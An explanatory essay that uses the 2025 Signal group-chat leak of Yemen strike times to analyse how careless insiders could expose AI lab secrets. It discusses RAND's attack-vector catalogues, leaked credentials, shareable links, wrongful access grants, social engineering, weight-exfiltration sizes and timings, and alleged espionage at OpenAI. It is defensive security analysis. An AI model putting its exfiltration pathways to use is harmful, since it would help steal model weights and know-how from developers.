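# The 2025 Signal Group-Chat Leak and Human Error in Protecting AI Model Weights

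## The Signal chat of March 2025 and what investigators found

In March 2025 senior United States government officials discussed a coming air strike on Yemen in a group chat on Signal, a free commercial messaging app. Michael Waltz, then President Donald Trump's national security adviser, had mistakenly added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor-in-chief of The Atlantic, to the nineteen-member group, so Goldberg received the launch times of American aircraft about two hours before the first strikes. He published his account nine days later, and reporters soon called the affair "Signalgate". The public record is unusually full for a security failure of this kind because The Atlantic printed almost the whole chat, and the Pentagon's inspector general compared it with the classified email it drew on and questioned ten officials under oath.

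Companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier AI developers or AI labs, have a comparable problem. Their most valuable secret is the model weights, the files of learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Producing the weights takes enormous amounts of computing, but copying them takes very little, and whoever copies them can run the model on other machines, where the developer can't monitor it. Some staff need access to the weights to do their jobs. Security specialists call anyone with authorised access an insider, whether employee, contractor or executive. The officials in the Signal chat were insiders but not spies or thieves, and their case raises the question of what stops a loyal, busy and senior person at a lab from exposing something they have a duty to protect. The parallel is loose, because a strike plan loses most of its value as a secret once the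 strike happens, while stolen weights stay useful for as long as the model is worth running.

### From the invitation to the second article

Goldberg received a connection request on Signal from a "Michael Waltz", and two days later he was in a group with much of the cabinet, according to The Atlantic's podcast episode *The Trump Administration Accidentally Texted Our Editor Their War Plans*. Bloomberg Government's *Atlantic Editor Included in Trump Team's War Plan Text Group* (2025) recounted that he had thought the request was fake. Waltz had created the group under the name "Houthi PC small group", Israel Hayom (2025) reported. The Houthis are the Iran-backed movement that the strikes targeted, and "PC" stands for principals committee, the heads of the national security departments. The members included Vice President JD Vance, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth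 and Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence.

The fullest chronology comes from the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2025), which reprinted the chat in its report DODIG-2026-021. Screenshots from Hegseth's phone date his invitation to the group to Friday 14 March, as do the Pentagon's lawyers. But the phone's clock ran twelve hours ahead of Washington, and Waltz promised more "later this evening" in his opening message, so the group must have started on the afternoon of Thursday 13 March, Washington time. Waltz asked each principal to name a staff member to coordinate over the next 72 hours. The next day the principals argued about whether to strike. Vance wanted to wait a month. Hegseth wanted to go ahead, and one of the risks he saw in waiting was that "this leaks, and we look indecisive". He promised "100% OPSEC", or operations security, which means keeping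 an adversary from learning one's plans.

At 20:54 that Friday, General Michael Kurilla emailed the plan for the strikes to the Pentagon's leadership. Kurilla headed US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. He sent the email over the department's network for secret material and marked it SECRET//NOFORN, which bars release to foreign nationals. Hegseth's staff gave him a copy in a packet of papers on Saturday morning. Hegseth spent that day in a temporary secure room at his home at Fort McNair in Washington, with a junior military assistant and a "personal communicator", a specialist whose sole job is to connect the secretary to other officials over approved systems.

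Hegseth spoke to Kurilla at 11:35. At 11:44 he used his personal phone to post what he called a team update to the Signal group. He wrote that the first F-18 fighters would launch at 12:15 and their strike window would start at 13:45. A second launch was set for 14:10, the drones would reach their targets at 14:15, and the second F-18 strike and the first Tomahawk missiles were set for 15:36. The sentence "We are currently clean on OPSEC," near the end of the post, also appears word for word in Kurilla's email.

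The first strikes came at about 13:45. By then Kurilla had sent an update with adjusted times. Hegseth's message still had the old ones, which allowed the inspector general to trace it to the Friday email. At 13:48 Waltz told the group that a building had collapsed, and at 17:20 Hegseth reported that the operation was "on time, on target". Congratulations followed, the last at 18:35. Some time later the app posted the notice "Jeff Goldberg left the group." The screenshots suggest that the officials missed it. Nobody in the chat remarked on it, and the next message, "This chat's kind of dead. Anything going on?", came from Vance nine days later, on the day The Atlantic published its story. Fiallo (2026), in *Pentagon Pete Humiliated as Damning New Signalgate Screenshot Emerges*, instead treated the notice as the moment when the officials learned of their mistake.

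Signal's encryption did not fail at any point. The app encrypts messages end to end, which means that the sender's phone scrambles each message and only the phones of the people in the conversation hold the keys to unscramble it. Neither someone tapping the network nor the organisation that runs the servers can read the messages in transit. But encryption doesn't protect a message after it arrives if a foreign intelligence service has broken into one of the phones or if someone in the group should not be there. Goldberg's phone held the same keys as everyone else's, so he could read the strike timetable.

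The Atlantic's first article appeared on 24 March and left out operational details that the magazine thought might be classified. The National Security Council said that the chain "appears to be authentic" (Fortune, 2025). Over the next day Waltz, Hegseth, Gabbard and the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, all said publicly that the chat had contained nothing classified. Their statements weakened the case for withholding the details, and The Atlantic printed them on 26 March. Former defence officials said that the exchange could have wrecked the operation and cost American lives (Shane, 2025, *‘Obviously classified’*). Also on 26 March, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee and its ranking member asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. The review was public by 3 April, when Shane (2025) covered it in *Watchdog to investigate Hegseth’s sharing of airstrike info on Signal*.

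### The inspector general's evidence

The office worked on the case from April to October 2025 and released its report on 4 December (McBrien, 2025, *Pentagon Inspector General Releases Report on Hegseth’s Signal Use*). Its investigators conducted sworn, recorded interviews with ten current and former officials from the offices of Hegseth and the department's chief information officer. They also obtained Kurilla's emails and compared the first one with the chat line by line. Hegseth declined to be interviewed and instead sent a one-page statement, which the investigators received on 25 July.

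Hegseth's office refused to give the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General access to his phone. It supplied screenshots from 27 March, by which time the strike message had disappeared. Someone had set the group's messages to delete after a week. Waltz extended this to four weeks shortly before his 13:48 message on the day of the strikes, but the new setting did not apply to messages already sent. The White House Counsel's Office had compiled a fuller copy from participants' phones and public sources, but the Pentagon refused to provide it on the ground that it had not created the record. The Inspector General's office therefore took its main text of the chat from a magazine's website.

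This hardly weakens the findings on the central point. A Pentagon lawyer argued that The Atlantic's transcript was unreliable because it was missing at least one message that was on Hegseth's phone. But Hegseth confirmed in his statement that he had typed the 11:44 message, and the investigators had the email it came from.

The Pentagon's inspector general has no authority over the White House, where Waltz worked, so the investigators had no power to examine how Goldberg was added to the group, the event that made the case famous. They also did not try to establish whether anybody had broken criminal law. Their report covers only Hegseth's conduct over roughly three days, measured against Defense Department rules.

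The inspector general's evidence about a second chat is weaker still. In April 2025, *Hegseth had second Signal chat with details of Yemen strike* (Copp, 2025) covered reports that Hegseth had sent strike details to another Signal group that included his wife and brother. *Pentagon watchdog finds Hegseth risked the safety of U.S. forces* (Bowman, Walsh and Moore, 2025) listed this among the inspector general's conclusions. It was written the day before the report's release and relied on the account of someone who had seen the document. The published report says only that one official told investigators Hegseth had posted the same information to a group called "Defense Team Huddle", which had members from outside the department. The investigators could not check this without Hegseth's phone.

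### Findings and the claim of "total exoneration"

The first of the report's four main conclusions favours Hegseth. Central Command had classified the email correctly, and part of his message matched it, but the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General accepted that he could decide whether the information was classified. The secretary is an original classification authority, an official with the legal power to make that decision. He outranks every other such authority in the department, and only the president can overrule him.

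The other three go against him. DoD Instruction 8170.01 bars staff from conducting official business on personal devices and from sending nonpublic information over unapproved messaging apps, and Hegseth did both. The instruction has an exception for critical needs when official channels are unavailable or impractical, but it could hardly have applied, since the room he was in had several secure ways to reach the same people. He and his office also failed to keep the messages as federal records. And by sending the number and strike times of crewed aircraft two to four hours before the strikes, he created a risk that could have resulted in a failed mission and "potential harm to U.S. pilots".

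Breaking Defense's *Signalgate IG report* observed that both parties said the inspector general's report proved them right. Hegseth wrote on social media, "No classified information. Total exoneration. Case closed. Houthis bombed into submission" (Klepper, Toropin and Finley, 2025, *Read the full report on Hegseth's use of Signal*). The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, took the same position. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, called the report "a damning review of an incompetent secretary of defense".

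Hegseth's claim that he shared no classified information is better founded than his critics tend to allow. If the person with the authority to classify a fact decides that it needs no protection, it is hard to say that he leaked a classified fact, and the inspector general did not say that Hegseth had. But Hegseth wrote that the details "were either not classified, or that I could safely declassify". He did not say which was the case, or when he made that decision. A Central Command official told the investigators in mid-April, a month after the strikes, that to the official's knowledge nobody had asked to declassify the information and it was still secret. Bowman and colleagues reported that the inspector general had not determined whether Hegseth had declassified anything by the time he sent the messages, so the report neither refuted nor confirmed his claim.

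The claim of "total exoneration" is wrong. The rule about phones and apps covers all nonpublic information, classified or not, so authority over classification is irrelevant to it. On records, the Pentagon's lawyer could point out that officials who use an unofficial account have twenty days to forward a complete copy to an official one, and that Hegseth's staff took their screenshots on the twelfth day. The lawyer added that Hegseth had been travelling and that someone else had set the messages to delete automatically. But the screenshots were not a complete copy, because the strike message had deleted itself five days before anyone took them.

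The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General made only one formal recommendation in the report, which was that Central Command check that its staff knew how to add classification markings to individual paragraphs. Kurilla had emailed the plan over the proper network, but his email was marked only at the top and bottom. The office made no recommendation about Hegseth's conduct because it regarded that conduct as one instance of a department-wide problem, which it addressed in a companion report on training.

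Little happened to the people in the chat, either. Waltz lost his post as national security adviser, but Trump made him ambassador to the United Nations instead of firing him, and on 4 December 2026 announced that he would become White House press secretary in January, according to Newsday's *Trump picks UN Ambassador Mike Waltz* (2026). Hegseth is still Secretary of Defense. Gabbard has since left her job as director of national intelligence, but Fiallo wrote that Trump punished nobody in the group except Waltz. Klepper and colleagues reported that members of Congress pointed out that a lower-ranking soldier who did the same would have faced dismissal or severe discipline.

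### A slip, a violation and a disputed judgement

The affair involved at least three different problems that the word "blunder" lumps together, and a measure that prevents one of them may do nothing about the others.

The usual way of separating them comes from the British psychologist James Reason, whose book *Human Error* (1990) became a standard text in the study of accidents. In a slip, the intention is right but the execution goes wrong, as when a nurse reaches for one vial and picks up the one next to it. In a mistake, here called a mistake of judgement, the action goes as planned but the plan is wrong. Reason treated violations separately, as knowing departures from a rule, usually for convenience and without any wish to do harm. The categories matter because the remedies differ. Another training course will not help much with slips, because the person already knew the right thing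 to do. Somebody who violates a rule also knew the rule, but had some reason for ignoring it.

In computer security, the term "unintentional insider threat" covers all three. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute defined it in 2013 as a person with authorised access who, without malicious intent, harms an organisation's information or systems, or substantially increases the chance of serious harm later. A person who deliberately breaks a rule, but without malice, can still meet the definition. It also doesn't require actual harm, so it applies here even though the Houthis never saw the messages and the pilots came home.

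Waltz meant to assemble the principals and their staff, and he added Goldberg by mistake, regardless of how Goldberg's number got into his phone. This was the only inadvertent part of the case. It is also the part most people remember, perhaps because anyone who has texted the wrong person can imagine doing it.

Using Signal for the strike plan was a violation, at least on Hegseth's part. The White House disputes this. *Pete Hegseth and Marco Rubio Stayed on Signal Chats, Records Show* (Gilmour, 2026) quotes a statement from its spokeswoman, Anna Kelly, calling Signal "an approved app that is pre-loaded on government phones". That may well be true of some phones and some uses, but Hegseth was on his own phone, and the Pentagon's instruction prohibits using such services for nonpublic information "regardless of the service's perceived appearance of security". Nobody could ask him under oath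 whether he knew the rule, but it was his own department's, the department had revised the instruction three days before the strikes, and he had a communications specialist at hand. It is less certain that Waltz, Vance and the others committed a violation, because a Pentagon instruction does not bind the White House and the inspector general had no power to look into the rules that do.

Using Signal in violation of the rules also made the accidental invitation possible. Waltz could not have added Goldberg by mistake on the Pentagon's secret network, because journalists have no accounts there, whereas anyone with a phone number could be added to a group on a consumer app. The alleged "Defense Team Huddle" messages, if they exist, would be a clearer example of a violation without an accident, because they would have given strike times to people outside the department who had been included on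 purpose.

That leaves Hegseth's decision that the details were safe to share. The message did what he intended, which by his account was to warn the principals before they had to call allied governments and face the press. If he was wrong, then, he made a mistake of judgement rather than a slip. He maintains that he was right. In his statement to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, he said that he named no targets or locations, that he kept to "overt actions" any observer in the area could see, that the details were useless without the ones he held back, and that the mission succeeded.

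It is true that the message contains no place names and identifies nobody, but the point about observers is much weaker. Hegseth posted at 11:44 and the first aircraft were to launch at 12:15, so for half an hour there was nothing overt to see, and no observer in Yemen could have known about the strikes planned for mid-afternoon. The message also said that the "target terrorist" was at his known location. A Houthi commander would not have needed a name to conclude that he might be the target and move. The inspector general thought that Houthi forces might have moved or tried to counter the aircraft if they had the message. The mission's success does not show that the message was harmless, because Goldberg, the only outsider known to have had the timetable in advance, published nothing until the strikes were over.

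## What AI lab staff can expose, and how it leads to the weights

Anyone who read Hegseth's message on the day of the strikes knew when the aircraft would launch, and needed no further access or skill to use that information. An engineer at an AI lab could not leak model weights this way, because nobody can type or paste trillions of bytes into a chat. But an engineer can send a password, a link, a name or an idea, and the damage depends on what a stranger could do with it.

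### Too large to text

A model's weights are made up of learned numbers called parameters. Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, so a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation, likewise estimated that frontier models took up terabytes and expected them to grow.

If a messaging app accepted attachments of up to 100 megabytes, someone sending a 2-terabyte file of model weights would have to cut it into 20,000 pieces. Sending one piece a minute, day and night, would take about two weeks, so nobody would do it by accident.

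Over a network connection of one gigabit per second, or 125 megabytes per second, the 2-terabyte file would take about 4.4 hours to copy. At ten gigabits per second it would take 27 minutes. Engineers can also shrink a model by storing each number less precisely, a technique called quantisation. At half a byte per number, the file shrinks to 500 gigabytes, and the slower connection could copy it in a little over an hour. The smaller model would probably perform somewhat worse than the original, but a thief might accept that.

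The large size of the weights protects them well against being sent to someone by accident. It also lets a security team watch for large transfers, and RAND thought that it made theft easier to monitor or prevent. It protects much less against a person who can already log in to a machine that holds the weights and has a few hours to copy them.

A careless message can give away that login by including a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder into a system. A fifty-character token fits on one line of a chat and takes up fifty bytes, 40 billion times less than the weights.

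### From a message to the weights

An "attack vector" is a single method of getting at something protected. RAND catalogued the vectors that threaten model weights, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by a second RAND team (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extended the catalogue to the ideas behind the models. The later report points out that real attackers usually chain several vectors together. A careless message typically supplies one link in such a chain. At least four kinds of message could do so, and they differ a good deal in how much work they leave for the attacker.

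The most obvious thing staff can expose is a credential. Suppose a training job fails because a colleague's token has expired, and an engineer pastes a working one into the team chat to restart it. The token is now on every phone and laptop in the group. Somebody who shouldn't be in the chat, or who has broken into a member's account, copies it and uses it to access the lab's systems. For many tokens, the system checks only whether the token is valid, not who is using it, so the stranger now has all the rights that came with it.

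What the stranger can do next depends on those rights. If the token can read the storage that holds the weights, the stranger can start copying them. If it opens only a test server, the stranger has to search that server for more credentials, or for a software flaw that leads to a more powerful account. The RAND catalogue lists this step as the expansion of illegitimate access. The attempt can easily fail, because the token may have expired or may work only from a company laptop, or there may be no path from the test server to the weights.

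Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. The experts judged that all five could use exposed credentials, including the lowest class, which is roughly one person with limited security expertise, several days and up to $1,000. This suggests that gaining initial access takes hardly any skill. It doesn't show that an amateur with a stray token could steal a frontier model, because the experts were rating attacks on know-how, which is scattered over many systems and easier to reach than the weights.

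A link to a file can be worse than a token, because it may lead straight to the weights. Many storage services let a user create a link that allows anyone who opens it to download the file without logging in. An engineer might make one to move a model to another cluster and then post it in the wrong channel. The weights could be lost this way only if somebody had put them, or a copy of them, in storage that allows such links, and the link stayed valid for the hours that a download takes. The catalogue has entries for both conditions, "incorrect configuration" and additional, less secure copies of sensitive data. The extra copies are probably the greater worry. Researchers have good reasons to make one when they want to test or compress a model, and it can easily remain in storage after the experiment ends.

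Mistakes in granting access come closest to what Waltz did. Companies usually give permissions to groups of accounts, and an administrator can add the wrong account to a group just as someone can add the wrong contact to a chat. The consequences can be larger, because the account can read everything the group can read until someone removes it, whereas Goldberg received only what the officials wrote. Staff can also grant access wrongly when a manager answers "approved" to a chat request from someone who appears to be a colleague, and an administrator acts on the answer. Software that scans outgoing messages for passwords would not flag that reply. Attackers try to cause such exchanges, which the catalogue lists as social engineering.

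The last kind of message contains details that its sender would not think of as secret, such as who is running the next training job, which data centre holds the finished model, which contractor looks after the network or who is travelling next week. These details save an attacker time, because there may be only a few dozen employees worth studying instead of several thousand. The catalogue's section on human intelligence lists ways an attacker could then target those employees, including bribes, extortion and seduction. The attacker still needs somebody's credential, so this is the longest and least certain of the four routes. It is also the hardest to police, because the staff who send these messages break no rule and sending them has no visible effect.

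The weights of leading models have leaked before. RAND wrote in 2024 that this had happened "irreversibly" at least once, and arguably twice. It cited March 2023 press reports on Meta's language model LLaMA, and reports on a model from the French company Mistral, widely known as "Miqu". Mistral's chief executive confirmed that leak in January 2024. Both models are far weaker than anything a leading lab would worry about now, but their leaks show that size alone doesn't keep weights from spreading. Such leaks are irreversible because a company can't delete files from strangers' disks the way it can cancel a leaked token.

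### Ideas that fit in a message

Know-how is the closest thing in an AI lab to the strike timetable, because an outsider can learn it by reading a message, without downloading a file or entering a system. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Examples include changes to a model's architecture and better ways to clean training data, improve a model after its main training or run it more cheaply. The definition excludes the weights, the raw data and anything already public.

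Some insights, such as a complete custom training system, can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, and stealing them resembles stealing any other software. Others can be explained in a few sentences, so they may lack the protection that the weights get from their size. Participants in the RAND study said that the central idea of something like the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The study found no strong relation between the value of an insight and how easy it is to defend.

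An insight also tends to exist in several places. A training recipe may be in the code, in an internal document and in the heads of the people who devised it. A lab that secures the code can still lose the recipe through the document or through an engineer who discusses work with outsiders.

The RAND catalogue for insights has 44 attack vectors in nine categories. Most come from the 2024 work on weights, but six are new, and RAND added them mainly because people can communicate an insight in ways that they can't communicate weights. They are:

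- elicitation, which means drawing information out of someone in conversation
- former employees
- surveillance from outside the workplace
- surveillance from inside it
- shoulder surfing, which is reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later gives insights away

Many of the 44 attack vectors, which range from unpatched software to armed break-ins and a military takeover, have little to do with careless staff. The experts' views of the vectors are more informative than the count. Twenty experts took part, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten at their own convenience. They consistently ranked human intelligence as the most serious category. They saw employees who let things slip in casual conversations, conference talks or social settings as a major risk that technical controls could not deal with alone. They also judged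 several vectors to be within reach of every class of attacker, including amateurs: exposed credentials, misconfigured systems, former employees, social engineering and tampering with the software that a lab gets from others. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, these work mainly because of human and process failures by the defender.

These are the opinions of twenty people, and the study did not count incidents. Incidents would be hard to count, because a lab would rarely find out that casual talk had harmed it. When an idea turns up at a competitor, the competitor may have overheard it, hired someone who knew it or thought of it independently.

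Some training insights are, in one respect, worth more than any single set of weights, because whoever learns them can apply them to every model they train from then on. Stolen weights provide a working model at once, with no further research, while a training method provides nothing to run until someone uses it to train a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had obtained this method before its inventors published it could have made every generation of their own language models much more usable.

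A stolen training recipe is of little direct use to anyone without the chips, data and engineers to follow it, though they could still sell it. A criminal gang would therefore generally prefer the weights, while a rival lab or a government with its own AI programme might well prefer the recipe.

From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models fell by half about every eight months, so better methods roughly tripled what a given stock of chips could do each year. At that average rate, a rival who learned a full year's worth of the field's new methods at once would gain about as much as from tripling its stock of chips. The loss from any one leak would normally be far smaller, because no single message contains a year's worth of methods and researchers published many of the most important ones openly. Still, the potential gain explains why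 a government that can't buy enough chips might put a lot of effort into eavesdropping on people who have plenty.

Know-how can also bring an attacker closer to using the weights. According to RAND, a thief who already has the weights needs only two more things to use them: computing power and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power to run a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The architecture is much smaller than the weights, and an engineer can remember it. Many more people also need to know it, including the researchers who look for improvements and the engineers who make the model run faster. RAND noted that a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights anyway, so keeping it secret is a weak defence, and someone who describes it in the wrong chat removes that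 defence. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

### What staff at OpenAI could read

Staff can expose in a message only what they know or can open, so it matters how widely a lab grants access. The most detailed public account concerns OpenAI. It is a Reuters report, published by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), that relied on five people familiar with the company's practices.

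OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, or "monorepo", the sources said. Many software companies like monorepos because they make it easier to change several programs together. But anybody at OpenAI who could open the code could also see the technical details of many of the company's projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. In the past, OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a workplace messaging app. Some employees worried that a determined outsider could find crucial information there.

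The repository was dense and complicated, which may have put off some would-be thieves. That protection has largely gone, because an AI agent can read through more code than a human intruder would have the patience for. The same must be true of old chat messages, so an engineer can no longer assume that nobody will find a detail they posted in a busy channel three years ago.

OpenAI disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo does not contain all of its code or the critical details of its models, including the weights. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Another person said that in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure.

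The two accounts can both be true, since OpenAI's reply concerns where the weights and the most sensitive projects are, while the employees' complaint is mainly about how much else a curious colleague could read. If so, a careless or compromised OpenAI employee could have exposed a good deal of know-how without being able to touch the weights. The complaint comes from anonymous sources, some of whom may have left on bad terms, but in its reported answer OpenAI addressed what the monorepo contains and did not deny that it exists.

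It is harder to say how many people can copy the weights, at OpenAI or anywhere else, though this would be the most useful figure. Technically, the number doesn't need to be high. RAND observed that although staff use the weights often, most of that use doesn't require free access to the full files. Like the public, a researcher can send questions to a model and study the answers without being able to download it. A lab with thousands of employees could in principle allow very few of them to copy the weights. Neither an open code repository nor a statement that the weights are "elsewhere" shows whether a lab has done this.

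### Two cases against former OpenAI staff

On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025, and prosecutors charged him in October with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The complaint alleges that the device had been there for about two days, and says that meetings in the room frequently covered proprietary research, product plans and the company's dealings with governments. Alfozan had no authority to attend those meetings.

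According to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), prosecutors have since also alleged that investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, many of which may contain trade secrets. They say that Alfozan had sorted AI-generated transcripts of some of them by date and content. They also say that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). He has not stood trial. A court freed him on a $1 million bond, which prosecutors asked a judge to revoke at a hearing on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). His lawyer says that he has complied with the conditions of his release and will not flee.

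If the charge is true, this was deliberate spying, not a slip like Waltz's. The case is relevant here because of how Alfozan allegedly prepared. AsiaOne reported that a court filing alleges he used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and to work out which company officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* (2026) added that, according to the authorities, he had asked AI chatbots about building addresses, meeting rooms and their capacity, and the calendars of the company's leadership.

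This case shows how harmless details can be used. The people who entered meetings in a calendar or wrote up a travel plan were doing their jobs, and no training course would or should have stopped them. The tool let one person combine these details quickly, without asking colleagues who might have wondered why. Three months earlier, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had warned of a related problem, that an internal AI tool with broad access might show restricted information to a user who has no right to see it. Nothing suggests that the OpenAI tool did this. It may have answered questions only from material that any employee could open, in which case the problem was how much employees could access, not a fault in the tool.

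OpenAI said on 13 October that it had no indications that he had inappropriately accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. It made the statement four days after the arrest, while the FBI was still investigating, and qualified it with the opening words "At this time". The later allegations don't contradict it, because a confidential file can be something other than source code, and a trillion weights are too many to photograph. If anything, the allegations fit the difference between weights and know-how, since a person with a microphone, a phone camera and a Dropbox account can take much of a lab's knowledge but hardly any of its model weights.

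A second dispute involves a more ordinary insider, a departing employee. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026) reported that OpenAI alleged in a court filing of 14 October 2026 that a former employee had sent more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts. He had come from Apple and returned there after six months at OpenAI. OpenAI says the files included detailed images and manufacturing data, and that he sent some just after midnight on 2 June, his last day. Apple denies the claims and says its own checks found no sign of OpenAI's confidential information, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts* (2026). The court has made no findings.

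The files are about hardware, so they have no direct bearing on model weights, and OpenAI made the accusation when it and Apple were already in litigation over Apple's trade secrets. OpenAI says it found out through a forensic investigation prompted by the lawsuit, and it told the court about four months after the files had gone. If the allegation is correct, more than a hundred confidential files went to personal accounts, and OpenAI might never have known if Apple had not sued it. A transfer of 2 terabytes would be far more conspicuous than a hundred documents, so the case is less relevant to whether OpenAI would notice the theft of a model than to whether it would notice the leak of a single line containing a token.

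### How long each secret matters

Hegseth's message could have helped the Houthis move or shoot only until the last event on his timetable, somewhat less than four hours after he sent it. After that, it mainly interested journalists, lawyers and the inspector general.

A leaked credential is a risk until the lab cancels it, which could take minutes or years. The Pentagon could have made the strike message harmless only by changing the plan for the strikes, but an engineer who pastes a token into the wrong chat and reports it at once may do no damage. The same is true of a leaked link or a wrongly added account. In each case, the lab may have time to prevent the loss if somebody notices the mistake and isn't afraid to admit it.

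Once a thief has copied a model's weights, their value depends on how long the model stays better than what anyone can get legally. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Suppose the best of these open models match a closed model three months after its release. A frontier model stolen at release would then give its new owner an advantage for about three months.

On that assumption the developer would lose a lead of three months, but the figure probably understates the harm that a thief could do. It counts from the day of release, and a lab has each new model for a while before then, so a thief who took one at that stage would be further ahead. Overall comparisons between models also average over many abilities. A model that is three months ahead overall may be much further ahead at finding flaws in software, for example, and that ability alone could be the reason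 for stealing it. The harm done with a stolen model, such as a break-in to a hospital's network, also isn't undone when a free equivalent appears.

Three months may even be too high for an attacker without a pressing purpose, though attackers who would go to the trouble of stealing a frontier model presumably have one. A thief needs hardware and time to get a very large model running, and every week spent on that comes out of the three months. A patient criminal might find it easier to wait for the free version than to rob one of the most heavily targeted companies in the world. The lab also already sells most of the model's abilities to any customer, but with restrictions and monitoring that a thief escapes.

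Know-how varies the most in how long it stays useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish between insights that become obsolete and those that someone else discovers independently, and they think that some insights give an advantage for only weeks while others could do so for years. Waiting for an open model doesn't help a rival here, because the model may match a method's results without revealing the method. The lab also has nothing to cancel, and it may not learn that the idea has leaked unless the competitor using it publishes.

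## How the wrong person gets added

A careless message can do far more damage when an outsider is in the chat. In the Signal case, an outsider was there almost from the start. The most detailed explanation is that Waltz selected the name he intended in his phone, but the number saved under it was the outsider's.

### A number under the wrong name

The Guardian reported this explanation in April 2025, citing three unnamed people familiar with an internal White House investigation. The Independent's *New report reveals how Jeffrey Goldberg’s number got into Mike Waltz’s phone* summarised their account.

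The mistake began in October 2024, when Goldberg emailed Trump's election campaign about a story on Trump's remarks about wounded soldiers. Somebody forwarded the email to Brian Hughes, a campaign spokesman. Hughes copied the text, including Goldberg's phone number, into a phone message to Waltz, who was then speaking for the campaign on national security. Waltz never called the number, but his iPhone saved it under Hughes's name through what the White House called a "contact suggestions update". By March 2025 Hughes was the spokesman for the National Security Council. When Waltz selected Hughes's name to add him to the group, Signal invited Goldberg instead.

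The mechanism is plausible. Apple's software searches a user's apps for names and numbers that seem to belong together and suggests saving them as contacts, according to iDownloadBlog's *How to disable suggested contacts on iPhone and Mac*. Goldberg's number reached Waltz in a message from Hughes. Most people who put a phone number at the bottom of a message put their own, so software that matches such a number to the sender would usually be right.

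Published accounts differ on whether Waltz approved adding the number. AppleInsider's *iPhone blamed for including journalist in highly classified bombing plans* says he accepted a number that his phone suggested, while one of The Guardian's sources described a function that adds the number by itself. A complaint on Apple's support forum suggests that the user may not always need to accept the suggestion. In *Siri Found New Contact Info*, ZapBrannigan13 (2020) described texts going to the wrong person because of a suggested number that was still unconfirmed. This is much the same fault, but one old complaint can't establish what Waltz's phone did.

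The White House has not published its review, and it had an interest in blaming a phone. Waltz said that he did not know Goldberg and that the number had been "sucked" into his phone. Goldberg told The Guardian, "I do know him and have spoken to him". The story about the contact card could still be true, since Waltz could have met Goldberg and had his number saved under the wrong name. But Waltz may simply have had Goldberg in his contacts and tapped the wrong entry.

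The two possibilities call for different precautions. Somebody who taps the wrong entry can catch the error by checking the screen again. If The Guardian's account is right, Waltz would have seen the name he wanted even if he had checked again. The fault would have been in his contacts for about five months at most before he used the entry. Reason's *Human Error* calls such faults latent errors because they have no effect until a later action triggers them. Telling people to be careful when they add someone to a group doesn't correct contacts that are already wrong.

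### Why the other members did not notice

Seventeen people besides Waltz and Goldberg were in the group, and none seemed to know Goldberg was there, according to Michigan Public's *The inside story of how a journalist was sent White House war* (2025). He appeared in Signal as "JG", according to Mediaite's *An Extraordinary Twist*.

Members may have seen different names for the same person. According to Signal's help page on mentions, when someone tags a person in a group, the other members see the name they have saved for that person, or the person's profile name if they have saved none. If the member list works the same way, Waltz's phone would have shown "Brian Hughes" while most of the others saw "JG". Waltz would have seen nothing odd, and the others would have had no way of knowing whom he had meant to invite.

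The initials are not a complete explanation, because the notice of Goldberg's departure in the screenshots from Hegseth's phone gives his full name. The screenshots were taken after The Atlantic published its story, so Goldberg may have changed his profile name by then, but the notice might also have shown his full name when it first appeared.

Waltz's request for staff names probably made an unfamiliar member look normal, since everyone expected people they didn't know to join. "JG" could have been any member's deputy. Hughes's absence was also harder to spot than a stranger, because only someone who knew he was supposed to be there could have noticed it.

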